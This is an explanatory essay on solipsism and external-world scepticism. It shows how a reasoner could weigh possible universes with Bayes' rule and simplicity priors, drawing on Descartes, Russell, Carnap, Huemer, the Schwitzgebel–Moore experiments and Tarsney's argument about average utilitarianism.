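# Solipsism and the real world: how a reasoner can define an external world through probabilities over possible universes

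## What can a reasoner start from if it trusts only its own thoughts?

Solipsism is the view that one's own mind is the only thing that exists, or the only thing whose existence one can know. Hardly anyone holds this view, but most people accept that they learn about the world only through experiences, and that those experiences could in principle occur without the world. Philosophers study solipsism because it seems to follow from this. The same difficulty arises for any reasoner, meaning anything that forms expectations from its own thoughts and experiences, whether a person or an idealised machine.

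A reasoner that trusts only its own thoughts still talks about tables, other people and distant stars, so it needs to explain what this talk means and what justifies it. One family of answers uses probabilities over possible universes. The reasoner considers many such universes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and asks which would produce the experiences it has. Its beliefs about the real world are then beliefs about the universes that keep most of the weight. The appeal of this approach depends on how little the reasoner starts with.

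### The sceptical argument

In *Meditations on First Philosophy* (1641), René Descartes set out to put aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. His senses had sometimes misled him about small or distant things, so he could not trust them completely. He could doubt even that he was sitting by the fire in a winter robe, because he had been convinced of the same thing while undressed and asleep in bed, and he found no sure way to tell waking from dreaming. Two and three make five even in dreams, but a powerful enough creator could make him go wrong about arithmetic too. He therefore imagined a malicious demon who uses all its power to deceive him, so that sky, air, earth, colours and sounds are illusions.

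*Skepticism*, by Juan Comesaña and Peter Klein in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a sceptical hypothesis about a proposition as one under which the subject would not know the proposition, but could not tell the situation apart from one in which they do know it. The standard argument has two premises. The first is that if I am justified in believing that I have a hand, I am justified in believing that I am not a handless mind deceived by a demon into thinking I have one. The second is that I am not justified in ruling out that I am such a mind. It follows from these premises that I am not justified in believing that I have a hand.

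The opening premise relies on a closure principle, which holds that someone who is justified in believing something is also justified in believing whatever it obviously entails. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued against this principle with an example. A father at the zoo sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and has good reason to believe that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not mules painted by the zoo, but neither the stripes nor the sign is evidence against painted mules. Comesaña and Klein reply that closure does not require the same evidence to support both beliefs. The father may have other grounds for ruling out painted mules, or may need such grounds before the stripes can count as evidence that the animals are zebras.

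The other premise is persuasive because the demon's victim has the same experiences as someone in an ordinary world, so it is hard to see which experience could be evidence against the demon. The underdetermination argument, which Echeverri (2025) counts in *Skepticism* as one of the two major sceptical arguments, uses this point directly. According to this argument, people lack reasons to believe in chairs, trees and other people because their evidence does not favour such things over a sceptical hypothesis. This is a claim about how evidence bears on competing hypotheses, which probability theory can state exactly.

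Russell pointed out in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) that asking other people does not help, because their testimony reaches me as sights and sounds, which are part of the experience in question. If I have no reason to believe in objects outside my experience, I have no reason to believe in other speakers except as figures in my dream. Russell granted that it is not logically absurd to suppose that the whole of life is a dream.

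### Three kinds of solipsism

The same experience is compatible with an ordinary world, a long dream, a deceiving demon, or nothing at all beyond the experience itself. Metaphysical solipsism asserts the last of these, that only my mind exists. Epistemological solipsism makes the weaker claim that I can know only my own mind, so nobody can settle whether anything else exists. Methodological solipsism is a rule to begin with one's own thoughts and experiences, and someone who follows it may end up believing in the whole of physics. (Philosophers of mind also use the phrase for an unrelated thesis about what fixes the content of mental states.) Descartes is the model case. He doubted the physical world in order to justify believing in it, and he argued that God is no deceiver and would not have given him a false inclination to believe in physical things. The probabilistic approach also starts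 from one's own thoughts, but it relies on a rule for weighing hypotheses instead of on God.

Solipsism is hard to state. In *Solipsism for everyone*, McCarty (2020) objects to Russell's formula "I alone exist" because it would be true of a lone survivor of a cosmic catastrophe, who need not be a solipsist. Stephen Thornton makes a similar point in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solipsism and the Problem of Other Minds*, and concludes that the solipsist is making a claim about meaning, namely that "pain" can mean only "my pain" and the idea of someone else's pain makes no sense. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, Thornton then argues that solipsism is incoherent because a solipsist needs a language to think the solipsistic thought, and a language is a public practice with shared rules, which presupposes other people.

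McCarty disputes this. He builds a formal version of solipsism whose adherent speaks an ordinary public language but reinterprets its sentences in terms of what appears to her. He argues that Wittgenstein's objection has no force against this version. He also shows that any valid deduction from premises that are true under her interpretation reaches a conclusion that is also true under it. A successful refutation that starts from what a committed solipsist accepts must therefore use some kind of inference other than deduction. McCarty's result concerns only his formal version, and Thornton could deny that this version captures anything a person could think. Methodological solipsism is in any case less exposed to the objection about language, because a reasoner can allow that it probably learned its words from other people and still ask what it could infer without relying on that.

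### How much does "my thoughts" grant?

Descartes found one proposition that the demon could not make false, "I am, I exist," which is true whenever he says it or conceives of it. He can be certain of it only while he is thinking, and it establishes only that he is a thing that thinks, not that he has a body. He counted sensation, in the sense of seeming to see or to grow warm, as a form of thinking, because he can be certain of it even if there is no light and no fire.

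Critics have argued that even this assumes too much. The physicist Georg Lichtenberg proposed saying "it thinks", as we say "it lightnings", without implying that anyone owns the thought. Russell held that when he looks at his table, it is certain that "a brown colour is being seen". He accepted that something sees the colour, but that thing might last only a moment and differ from whatever has the next experience. Later, in *A History of Western Philosophy* (1945), he called the word "I" in "I think" illegitimate and wrote that Descartes should have begun from "there are thoughts".

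Christopher Peacocke has defended Descartes by arguing that anyone who grasps the concept of thinking and is aware of their own thinking has conclusive reason to judge "I am thinking". Merlo (2019), in *A Defence of Lichtenberg*, answers with two imaginary communities. The monoselfists believe that each brain supports one self, while the poliselfists believe that each brain supports several selves, which think jointly. On noticing a thought, the poliselfists are prepared to say at most "we are thinking". Both communities understand the concepts and have the same kind of inner awareness, but they hold different theories about selves. Merlo concludes that the step from awareness of a thought to "I am thinking" takes for granted a theory that nobody can establish by reflection alone. His defence assumes that experience itself does not present a single owner, though some philosophers believe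 it does.

The reasoner must also give up trust in memory, which is a larger loss. Descartes included his "lying memory" among the things to doubt, and Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, described a dream that shows why. He was terrified of the police because he "remembered" that he and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead had murdered the politician David Lloyd George a month earlier. A recollection is a present event, and it can occur whether or not the past event did. A solipsist who wants to be safe from error must therefore retreat to what Russell called "solipsism of the moment", and admit to not knowing whether they had a past or will have a future. Russell thought that no solipsist had ever gone so far. In *Human Knowledge* (1948), he concluded that halfway positions have no logical justification, because someone who accepts a past they don't remember has already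 accepted principles of inference, and the same principles lead to the things they refuse to believe in.

The strictest starting point is a single moment of experience, including whatever seems in that moment to be a memory. A reasoner can do very little from there, because following an argument takes time, and a reasoner that distrusts its memory of the premises cannot use them. Probabilistic theories generally assume more, typically a record of past experiences and the ability to calculate. A sceptic can reject these assumptions.

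### Possible universes and Bayes' rule

A possible universe is a complete way things could be, with its laws and its whole history. It may or may not contain the reasoner. The reasoner does not know which possible universe is the actual one, so it spreads its confidence over many of them. The prior of a universe is the probability that the reasoner gives it before taking any evidence into account. The likelihood is the probability that the evidence would occur if that universe were the actual one. Bayes' rule combines the two. For a universe U and evidence E,

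P(U | E) = P(E | U) × P(U) / P(E)

Here P(U) is the prior, P(E | U) is the likelihood, and P(U | E) is the probability of U once the evidence is in. The divisor P(E) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the universes under consideration, and its job is to make the new probabilities add up to one. When the reasoner compares two universes, the divisor is the same for both and drops out:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × ratio of the likelihoods

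Suppose a reasoner considers only three universes. In the ordinary universe, there is a sun, and it appears every morning. In the demon's universe, there is no sun, but a demon produces the experience of a sunrise every morning. In the coin-toss universe, the reasoner has a 50% chance of experiencing a sunrise each morning. The reasoner initially assigns a high probability to the coin-toss universe, then experiences ten sunrises in a row.

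| Universe | Prior | Likelihood of ten sunrises | Prior × likelihood | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.793 |
| Demon's | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.198 |
| Coin-toss | 0.90 | 1/1,024 | 0.0009 | 0.009 |

Ten mornings reduce the probability of the coin-toss universe from 90 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but they do not help the reasoner choose between the ordinary universe and the demon's. The ordinary universe began four times as probable as the demon's and remains so, because the likelihoods are equal. Another ten thousand sunrises would not change that ratio. A second reasoner who began with the two priors swapped would see the same mornings, make no mistake in arithmetic, and still find the demon's universe four times as probable as the ordinary one. The same holds when the predictions are uncertain, as long as both universes give each experience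 the same probability, such as 0.3. A universe that contains only the stream of experience could replace the demon's in the table, with the same result.

The demon hypothesis matches the ordinary universe's predictions exactly only if it states that the demon imitates a world with a sun. If the demon might show its victim anything, ten sunrises have a low probability, and seeing them makes the hypothesis less probable relative to the ordinary universe, as happens with the coin-toss universe. A reasoner may give the more specific demon only a small part of the prior it would give to demons in general, in which case the ordinary universe's advantage over that demon comes from the prior rather than the sunrises.

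The cancellation also depends on treating experiences as the evidence. Comesaña and Klein explain that Timothy Williamson rejects this and takes a person's evidence to be what that person knows. Someone who has hands and knows it then has evidence that the demon's victim lacks. The likelihoods would differ, since "I have hands" has probability zero in a universe without hands. A methodological solipsist cannot start with this reply, because it assumes knowledge of the external world. For a reasoner restricted to its own experiences, the choice between an ordinary world and a perfect imitation depends only on the prior, which is why theories built on this approach focus mostly on where priors come from.

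Russell accepted that he could logically be dreaming, but he thought that real objects causing his sensations were a simpler explanation of the facts of his life. To turn this idea into a prior, one needs a way to measure simplicity.

### Programs and description length

Computer science offers such a measure. A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Programs are stored as strings of bits, each a 0 or a 1, so every program has a definite length. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer when given the right program. An ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. With suitable software, it can imitate an old games console or another make of laptop. The description length of a thing, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine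 produce that thing.

Two strings of 32 digits show the idea:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001011100101000111101100100

An instruction to print "01" sixteen times produces the upper string. The lower string has no obvious instruction shorter than one that quotes all 32 digits. The difference in length is small here because the instruction to repeat also takes up space. But at a million digits, the repeating string needs only the same short program with a larger number in it, while a patternless string needs a program about a million bits long.

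Some strings that look random have short programs. The binary digits of pi look random, for example, but a short program can compute as many of them as anyone wants. Such strings are rare because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Of all the strings of a given length, fewer than one in 500 can have a program that is ten or more bits shorter than the string itself.

The measure extends from strings to universes if a program can compute a universe's history from its laws and starting state. A reasoner can then give higher priors to universes with shorter programs, and Ray Solomonoff's universal prior is one exact rule of this kind. A program's length depends little on the size of the universe it produces. A very short program that encodes a few laws and a simple starting state may generate a history with billions of galaxies, while a small universe full of arbitrary detail may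 need a very long program.

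## Is the external world built out of experience or inferred from it?

A reasoner that weighs possible universes treats its experiences as evidence about something beyond them. Phenomenalists deny that there is anything beyond experience to find out about. They hold that statements about tables and planets are shorthand for statements about experience, so anyone who knew enough about experience would have nothing left to infer. Their opponents usually say that tables and planets exist independently of experience, and that people are justified in believing in them because they explain why experience follows the patterns it does. The dispute matters for the probabilistic approach because, on the phenomenalist view, the ordinary universe and the demon's perfect imitation of it are not competing hypotheses.

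### Objects as patterns of experience

John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), defined matter as a "permanent possibility of sensation". Someone who sees a sheet of paper on a table and then goes into another room still believes the paper is there. On Mill's account, they believe that they would see it again if they went back. The possible sensations come in stable groups, so someone who can see the paper can also expect to feel it if they touch it.

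This definition leaves the sceptic with few objections. Suppose a demon gives its victim every experience of paper, including the ones the victim would have on going back to look. Then everything Mill means by "there is paper on the table" is true, and the victim is not mistaken in believing it. But the definition also gives an odd account of causes. If a fire burns down in an empty room and someone later sees the ashes, Mill has to say that mere possibilities of seeing flames caused an actual sight of ashes.

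Russell, in *Our Knowledge of the External World* (1914), tried a related definition, in which a table is the collection of its appearances from every viewpoint, including viewpoints that nobody occupies. Rudolf Carnap took the idea furthest in *Der logische Aufbau der Welt* (the *Aufbau*, 1928). He called his starting point "methodological solipsism" and began with "elementary experiences", each of which is the whole of one person's experience at a moment, not yet divided into sights and sounds. His only basic relation holds between two experiences when the person recalls the earlier one as similar in some respect to the later one.

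Carnap meant to define everything else from this basis. He grouped experiences that resemble one another and let the groups stand for qualities, such as a shade of blue at one place in the visual field. He then sorted the qualities into senses. Colours and musical notes fall into separate classes because a chain of close resemblances links any two colours but never a colour and a note. He could identify sight without mentioning eyes or light, by the five dimensions along which its qualities vary, two for position and three for colour. Next he assigned colours to points of space and time, each given by four numbers. From these he defined physical objects, his own body and finally other people's minds. If the definitions worked, every scientific sentence would be short for a very long sentence about remembered resemblances.

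In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine objected to the step at which Carnap assigns colours to points in space. Carnap gave guidelines for this step instead of a definition. Under them, the reasoner assigns colours in the most orderly way that fits its experience, and revises old assignments when new experience favours different ones. Quine described the aim as "the laziest world compatible with our experience". A reasoner can use such guidelines to choose between complete assignments, but not to translate "there is blue at this point" into a sentence about experiences, because the right colour for one point depends on the colours of all the others. Quine concluded that a single sentence about objects has no confirming experiences of its own, and that we test large bodies of theory together against experience.

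Roderick Chisholm (1948) had already given a more direct argument against C. I. Lewis. Lewis held that "there is a doorknob in front of me" implies that if I seem to see the doorknob and seem to reach for it, I will feel it. Chisholm replied that if my hand is numb, I can seem to see the doorknob and reach for it but feel nothing, even though it is still there. Adding premises can't make a valid deduction invalid, so if the statement about the doorknob implied the one about experience, it would still do so when my hand is numb. A phenomenalist can add "provided that my hand is working normally", but that is another statement about a physical object, which the phenomenalist promised to translate into statements about experience.

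Lewis replied that the doorknob's presence implies only that the feeling is probable. This resembles the likelihood of an experience given a hypothesis more than a translation of the hypothesis into experience, and how probable the feeling is still depends on the state of the hand. Under Carnap's guidelines, the reasoner chooses the most orderly world that fits its experience. Both repairs bring phenomenalism close to comparing hypotheses about a world, the method Russell had recommended in 1912.

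### Objects as the best explanation

In *The Existence of Matter*, a chapter of *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell used the example of a cat to argue that real objects make for a simpler account of our experience. He sees the cat in one part of the room and later in another. If the cat exists when he is not looking, it walked across, but if it is only a set of his sensations, it sprang into being in the new place without ever having been anywhere in between. A cat that exists between meals can also get hungry between them, but it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it did not exist. A solipsist also has trouble explaining why patches of colour, which cannot be hungry, behave as a hungry animal would. Russell thought human speech was a much harder case for the solipsist, because it is very difficult to believe that the words we hear express no thoughts.

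Eric Schwitzgebel and Alan Moore, in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, share Russell's aim but find his argument weak. Hungry cats and talking people also appear in dreams. Russell answered that science can more or less explain dreams if there is a physical world, but a solipsist can similarly explain the cat as an imperfect projection of what she knows about herself from introspection. Schwitzgebel and Moore also find it strange to call a world with billions of people and far more objects simpler than a single stream of experience.

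Description length helps with this last complaint, since it depends little on how many objects a universe contains. But this does not show that a program for the stream alone would be longer. The cat example also doesn't count against a deceiver, who could make the cat look hungry at the right times.

Jonathan Vogel argued against the hypothesis of a deceiver in a series of papers from 1990 onwards, and Hasan (2018) reconstructs his argument in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*. Vogel describes a sceptical hypothesis in which a computer feeds someone experiences and holds one file for every object in the ordinary world. Where wind would move a sheet of paper, the wind file activates the file for the moving paper, and the files produce the usual sensations. Every part of the ordinary hypothesis has a counterpart in the computer hypothesis, with the same pattern of causes, so the computer hypothesis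 seems to explain experience equally well.

Vogel replies that the computer needs extra laws. Two ordinary objects cannot occupy the same place at the same time, and he takes this to follow from what it is to be an object in space. The files have only a stand-in for location, such as a magnetic state, and nothing about magnetic states prevents two files from sharing one. To keep up the illusion, the computer needs a further rule that no two object files share a stand-in location. This rule could have been otherwise, so the sceptic has to assume it. The ordinary hypothesis gets the same result without this assumption, so it is simpler.

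The example is open to doubt, because if solid things exclude one another through forces between their particles, their exclusion is a law of nature after all. Vogel can use geometry instead. Any side of a triangle is shorter than the other two combined. This holds for any real distances, but a computer needs a rule to enforce it for the quantities that stand in for distances.

Hasan thinks that an imaginative demon escapes this reply too. Suppose the demon causes experiences by picturing a detailed world in three-dimensional space. If it understands space perfectly, it cannot picture a triangle that breaks the rule, so its picture obeys geometry as automatically as real space does. Kevin McCain answered a similar objection by saying that the demon hypothesis needs the additional assumptions that the demon chooses to picture such a space and keeps to its choice. Hasan responds that the ordinary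 hypothesis must also assume that space has some particular arrangement and that it stays fairly stable.

Laurence BonJour argued that the demon hypothesis depends on the ordinary one. For the deception to work, a world like the one the demon imitates would have to be able to produce these experiences, and the demon would also have to succeed in imitating it. The ordinary hypothesis requires only the first of these. BonJour was tentative about this argument, because an all-powerful deceiver would necessarily succeed, and a necessary truth does not make a hypothesis less probable. The comparison is easier to defend for a reasoner that measures simplicity by program length. If the demon works by running through a complete model of the ordinary world, a program for the demon's universe has to specify both the model and the demon.

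Hasan's own argument uses the shapes that appear in the visual field. A coin looks round from the front, like a line from the edge, and elliptical from most other positions. One rule of projection gives the outline for every position, and it also explains why the bushes beside a railway rush past the window while a distant barn barely moves. A computer that used a separate law for each position and outline would need a very long list of laws. The sceptic could let the computer calculate the projections, but the computer would then contain a model of three-dimensional objects as well as the equipment to run it.

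Gifford (2013), in *Skepticism and elegance*, objects that explanations like Vogel's ignore the difference between having a property and appearing to have it. A ball's roundness does not by itself explain why it looks round to someone. Hasan's rule of projection explains the shape of the image that reaches the eye, but not why an experience accompanies that image. If the ordinary hypothesis needs a special law to explain this, it loses some of its advantage over the hypothesis that a demon produces experiences directly.

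### How much do sceptical hypotheses predict?

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that the sceptic's argument fails whether the deceiver might produce any experience at all or is defined as an imitator of the ordinary world. His example is the hypothesis that I am a brain in a vat and scientists use a computer to supply my experiences. The broad version includes only this, while the narrow version adds that the experiences are like those of a normal human life.

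Huemer illustrated how little the broad version predicts by having a program generate 200 pictures, each 1,000 by 1,000 points, with a random colour at every point. All of them looked like static. Almost all possible arrangements of colour depict nothing, and he argues that almost all possible sequences of experience would be equally meaningless. If the vat's computer could produce any of these sequences, and the reasoner has no grounds for expecting one over another, then coherent experience has a probability close to zero.

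A sceptic may object that the scientists would not choose experiences at random. Huemer agrees that considering their aims is a better way to assess the hypothesis, but he thinks the result is much the same. The scientists might want to produce pleasure, the sensation of purple or a funny simulation, and he thinks many such aims make more sense than perfectly copying a dull life in the early twenty-first century. They would also need equipment that never visibly fails and a program, perhaps billions of lines long, with no noticeable bugs.

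The sceptic can write coherent experience into the hypothesis, which then predicts it with certainty. The improbability moves from the likelihood to the prior:

P(narrow) = P(broad) × P(coherent experience | broad)

If the broad hypothesis had a prior of 10 per cent and gave coherent experience a chance of one in a million, the narrow hypothesis would have a prior of one in ten million. Huemer compares this to rejecting Newton's theory of gravity because God might be pushing the planets along the orbits it predicts. God could equally have pushed them along any other orbits, or changed their orbits on New Year's Day, so the observed orbits are very improbable on the God hypothesis unless it stipulates them.

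Huemer agrees that the ordinary hypothesis has to include lasting objects that obey laws, because accurate perception of a chaotic world would look like static. But the vat, the brain and the computer are lasting objects too, so the sceptic makes the same assumption and still fails to predict orderly experience. Huemer's comparison also assumes that perception in the ordinary world is reliable. A sceptic could ask how much that assumption lowers the probability of the ordinary hypothesis, since there might be many ways to connect a mind to an orderly world without it perceiving that world accurately.

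Huemer also relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when a reasoner has no reason to think one more likely than another. The principle can give conflicting answers. Suppose a traveller covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all durations are equally probable, the chance that the trip took under an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally probable, the chance is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed explains the duration. He adds that both of his ways of applying the principle to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis favour the ordinary world, but this does not show that every reasonable way of applying it would.

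A sceptic can also grant that the ordinary-world hypothesis is simpler and ask why that makes it more likely to be true. A general answer requires an argument about priors, but even a reasoner who accepts a preference for simplicity may gain less support for the ordinary world than expected. Bradley (2021), in *Objective Bayesianism and the Abductivist Response to Scepticism*, considers universes with different numbers of nested simulations. There is a smallest number of layers but no largest, and the probabilities must add up to one, so he gives the highest prior to a universe with no simulations. A reasoner could follow this rule and give that universe 10 per cent, the next 9 per cent, the next 8.1 per cent, and so on. The simplest hypothesis would then be more probable than any single alternative but would still have a 90 per cent chance of being false.

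Bradley considers another argument, which counts versions of each hypothesis. Newton's laws either hold or fail in each universe, so there are two possibilities if there is one universe and four if there are two. If the one-universe and two-universe hypotheses each start with probability 1/2, each one-universe version gets 1/4 and each two-universe version gets 1/8. This makes any particular sceptical story less probable, but doesn't change the total probability of all the sceptical stories. Bradley concludes that simplicity gives the ordinary world only modest support. He sets Huemer's argument aside by comparing only hypotheses that entail the evidence, so his conclusion is about the support that simplicity gives apart from any support from the likelihoods.

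### Does perception need an inference at all?

Few people base their belief that they have hands on a comparison of explanations. G. E. Moore, in *Proof of an External World* (1939), held up his hands, said "here is one hand" and "here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He thought he knew these premises better than any philosophical principle that could count against them. The proof is no use against someone who doubts the premises. But Moore was also arguing that the burden lies with the sceptic, who has to start from something more certain than the premises Moore is asked to give up.

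Phenomenal conservatism turns part of this attitude into a principle. If something seems true to a person and they have no reason to doubt it, they have some justification for believing it. Huemer, its best-known defender, argues that sceptics also depend on the principle, since they accept the premises of their arguments because those premises seem true. He sees no conflict between the principle and his argument about vats, and says that the sceptical argument fails for more than one reason.

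Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, suggests that stories about demons persuade people because they offer a rival explanation of experience, which makes ordinary perceptual beliefs look like explanations too. He thinks the sceptic is wrong to treat these beliefs as explanations, and that perception justifies them without any explanatory inference. Littlejohn raises a related difficulty by asking what data the external world is supposed to explain, and how anyone has access to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes views on which people are entitled to dismiss sceptical hypotheses without evidence against them.

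These views describe ordinary belief better than Vogel's argument does. Russell said that belief in the external world is instinctive, and that people can have reason to give up an instinctive belief only when it clashes with others. But these views run into difficulty when the reasoner assigns probabilities. Roger White, in *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), pointed out that if a demon is making me seem to see a hand, I am certain to have that experience. By Bayes' rule, having the experience cannot make this demon less probable, and it makes the demon more probable if there was any chance of my not having it. The experience can still raise the probability that I have a hand, but it cannot be what entitles me to dismiss the demon. A defender can deny that justification follows probability so closely. A reasoner that uses Bayes' rule for everything cannot give this reply, so it can dismiss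 the demon only if it had already given it a low prior.

### Three experiments from inside solipsism

Schwitzgebel and Moore tested whether experience could count against solipsism using only assumptions a solipsist would accept. They targeted radical solipsism, the view that nothing exists except one person's stream of conscious experience, not even an unconscious part of that person's mind. Schwitzgebel, the subject, allowed himself to rely on knowledge of his current experiences, memories formed since the experiments began, and ordinary scientific reasoning. He did not assume that he had existed the day before.

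Solipsists can accept that they have experiences they cannot control, because they do not claim to control their experience. Schwitzgebel willed himself to draw the queen of clubs from a pack and drew the ten of diamonds, but this does not refute solipsism. The colours that people see with their eyes closed are also unpredictable, and they could follow laws of their own. Schwitzgebel and Moore therefore looked for evidence of something that calculates, remembers or plans better than the solipsist's conscious mind, which is all that exists if solipsism is true.

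In the prime number experiment, a spreadsheet produced 20 four-digit numbers, none divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime, displayed the spreadsheet's answers, and then worked out the answers by hand. His calculations agreed with 11 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's answers, a difference that had a probability below 0.02 of arising by chance. When he repeated the test with Roman numerals, they agreed with 13 of his guesses and 19 of the spreadsheet's answers, with a probability of about 0.05. He later found that both disagreements with the spreadsheet came from his own mistakes, so all 40 of its answers were correct.

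In the memory experiment, Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice. Schwitzgebel recalled 7 and recognised 14 in a list of 40. With 20 three-letter groups and a two-minute delay, he recalled 8 and recognised 18. Moore then showed him lists that he said were the originals. If nothing exists outside experience, nothing could have preserved the items Schwitzgebel had forgotten, so he needed a way to check the lists without trusting Moore.

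Moore had built the lists from simple rules, taking the numbers from the decimal expansion of 1/2012 and the letters from every other letter of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Schwitzgebel confirmed that the lists he now saw followed these rules throughout and contained the items he remembered. He and Moore estimated that, even among a billion simple rules, the chance that any would happen to fit at least seven remembered items was about one in a million. The original lists had therefore almost certainly followed the same rules and included the items he had forgotten.

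In the last experiment, Schwitzgebel played 20 games of speed chess against Moore, with about five seconds for each move. He lost 17 and drew one. If the two were equally good, Moore would win at least 17 of the 19 games that weren't drawn less than once in a thousand times. Schwitzgebel reported that he was trying hard to win and often saw why a move was clever only after Moore had made it.

A solipsist's best reply is that laws connect the experiences directly to one another, without anything outside them. Schwitzgebel and Moore accept such laws for simple cases, such as the way the visual field shifts when the eyes seem to move. The spreadsheet would need a stranger law, one that makes the words "prime" and "nonprime" depend on whether a numeral stands for a prime number, although the numerals for primes share no visible feature and Schwitzgebel did not know the answers. In the memory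 test, an experience would have to bring back a forgotten sequence after a gap, or a later experience would have to cause an earlier one. People can dream of losing at chess, but Schwitzgebel says that his dreams are vague or unrealistic about the moves.

None of this rules out a solipsist who accepts strange laws. Schwitzgebel and Moore answer that a version of solipsism built to match every prediction of the ordinary world makes no predictions of its own, which scientists would count as a defect. The memory test adds a more specific problem. A law that restores forgotten items must use information that was in the earlier experience but is missing from all the experience in between. The solipsist can call this a law about experience, but it serves the same function as a hidden store of information.

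The experiments support only the existence of something beyond conscious experience, which could be a material world, a demon or an unconscious part of Schwitzgebel's own mind. Even this conclusion depends on his memory having been reliable that day. Moore added in a footnote that he could not use the same argument to show that Schwitzgebel exists, because Moore had been the better player in these experiments.

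### Is solipsism underrated?

One argument for solipsism starts from consciousness. Solipsism and materialism, the view that everything is physical, each have one basic kind of thing. But materialists have to explain how moving particles give rise to experience, and none has an explanation that satisfies most philosophers. Solipsists avoid this problem because they take experience as basic. However, they struggle to explain why experience is orderly and why other people behave so much like oneself, both of which materialists can explain easily. By this argument, materialism has a low prior and solipsism has a low likelihood, so the contest is closer than most people suppose.

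The two penalties probably differ greatly in size. Someone who finds consciousness baffling might for that reason consider materialism a hundred or a thousand times less probable. If solipsism is only the claim that experiences occur, it gives no reason to expect that a dropped cup will fall, or that the next moment will resemble the last. Orderly sequences are a tiny fraction of all possible ones, as Huemer's pictures of static illustrate, so a hypothesis on which every sequence is equally probable would become far more than a thousand times less probable within moments.

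Solipsists can add laws that make experience orderly. To predict what a physicist sees in the laboratory, these laws would have to match the predictions of quantum mechanics, and there is no obvious reason why they should be shorter than the physicist's. This kind of solipsism makes the same predictions as materialism with laws of similar length, and differs mainly in denying that the world described by the equations exists. A defender may still call it simpler because it posits fewer kinds of thing. That is a claim about what exists rather than about the length of the laws, and the reasoner would have to decide whether its prior should favor this kind of simplicity.

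Materialists can also challenge the penalty for consciousness. A person who understood electrons but had never heard of computers could not explain how a laptop proves theorems, but only because they didn't know enough. They would be wrong to conclude that the laptop used something besides electrons. A solipsist will answer that proving theorems is a task, which a mechanism can obviously carry out, whereas feeling pain is not a task. How large the penalty should be depends on this disagreement, but it would have to be enormous to outweigh solipsism's failure to predict order.

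### Why a tiny credence can matter

An improbable view can still affect what someone ought to do. Tarsney (2021), in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, shows this with average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the average lifetime welfare of every being that has welfare. Tarsney cautiously estimates that there have been more than 6 × 10¹⁸ such beings, counting only mammals since the extinction of the dinosaurs. Improving one life hardly changes an average over that many, but it changes the average far more if solipsism is true, because then there is only one life.

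In Tarsney's example, Ava is an average utilitarian who gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. She believes that if other minds exist, there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare. To find the expected effect of each choice, she multiplies its effect in each case by the probability of that case and adds the results.

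| Choice | Change in the average if others exist | Change in the average if only Ava exists | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the others | 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Ava would almost certainly do a million times more good by helping others, but helping herself has a thousand times the expected value. She ought to be selfish unless her credence in solipsism is below about one in a trillion. A total utilitarian does not face this problem because they add up welfare instead of averaging it, so a unit of welfare counts the same however many beings exist.

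Tarsney argues that one in a billion is a low credence to give solipsism. He thinks that nobody should be more than 90 per cent sure that common sense is basically right about the nature of reality. Most of the other 10 per cent can go to possibilities that nobody has thought of, but he would keep at least 1 per cent overall for known alternatives. Solipsism is one of these, and he doubts that thousands of others are as plausible. In an informal survey of 32 people on social media, the median credence in solipsism was 1 per cent among those who gave a precise figure. In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel gives about 1 per cent to all radically sceptical scenarios combined, so his credence in solipsism alone can be no higher.

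Ava could ignore very small probabilities, but the same effect occurs with larger ones. Suppose an average utilitarian is 99 per cent sure that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare, and 1 per cent sure that it will contain only 10²⁰. A given improvement to one life still counts 10²⁸ times more, in expectation, in the smaller universe. Another proposal is to divide expected total welfare by expected population, but Tarsney shows that this rule can rank an option higher even if it has lower average welfare whatever the world turns out to be like.

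*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* appeals instead to the self-indication assumption, a rule that raises the probability of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains. Applied to Ava's figures, the rule would cut her credence in solipsism from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷, and helping others would again have the higher expected value. But the rule also raises the probability of universes with ever larger populations, and in an infinite one Ava almost certainly could not change the average.

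## How can probability be spread over every possible universe?

Tarsney stipulated Ava's credence of one in a billion in solipsism. A reasoner that has to choose its own priors needs a rule that assigns a probability to every possible universe. If there are infinitely many universes, the rule can't give them all the same probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. Any positive probability would add up to more than one over enough universes, and a probability of zero for each would add up to zero.

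Spreading probability evenly over a continuous range causes a different problem, because each single value gets probability zero. Suppose a device prints a 1 with some fixed but unknown probability, and the reasoner treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After ten 1s in a row, the reasoner should expect another 1 with probability 11/12. But it must still give probability zero to the hypothesis that the device always prints 1, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) point out in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that such a reasoner could see a million black ravens, and no others, and still be certain that not all ravens are black.

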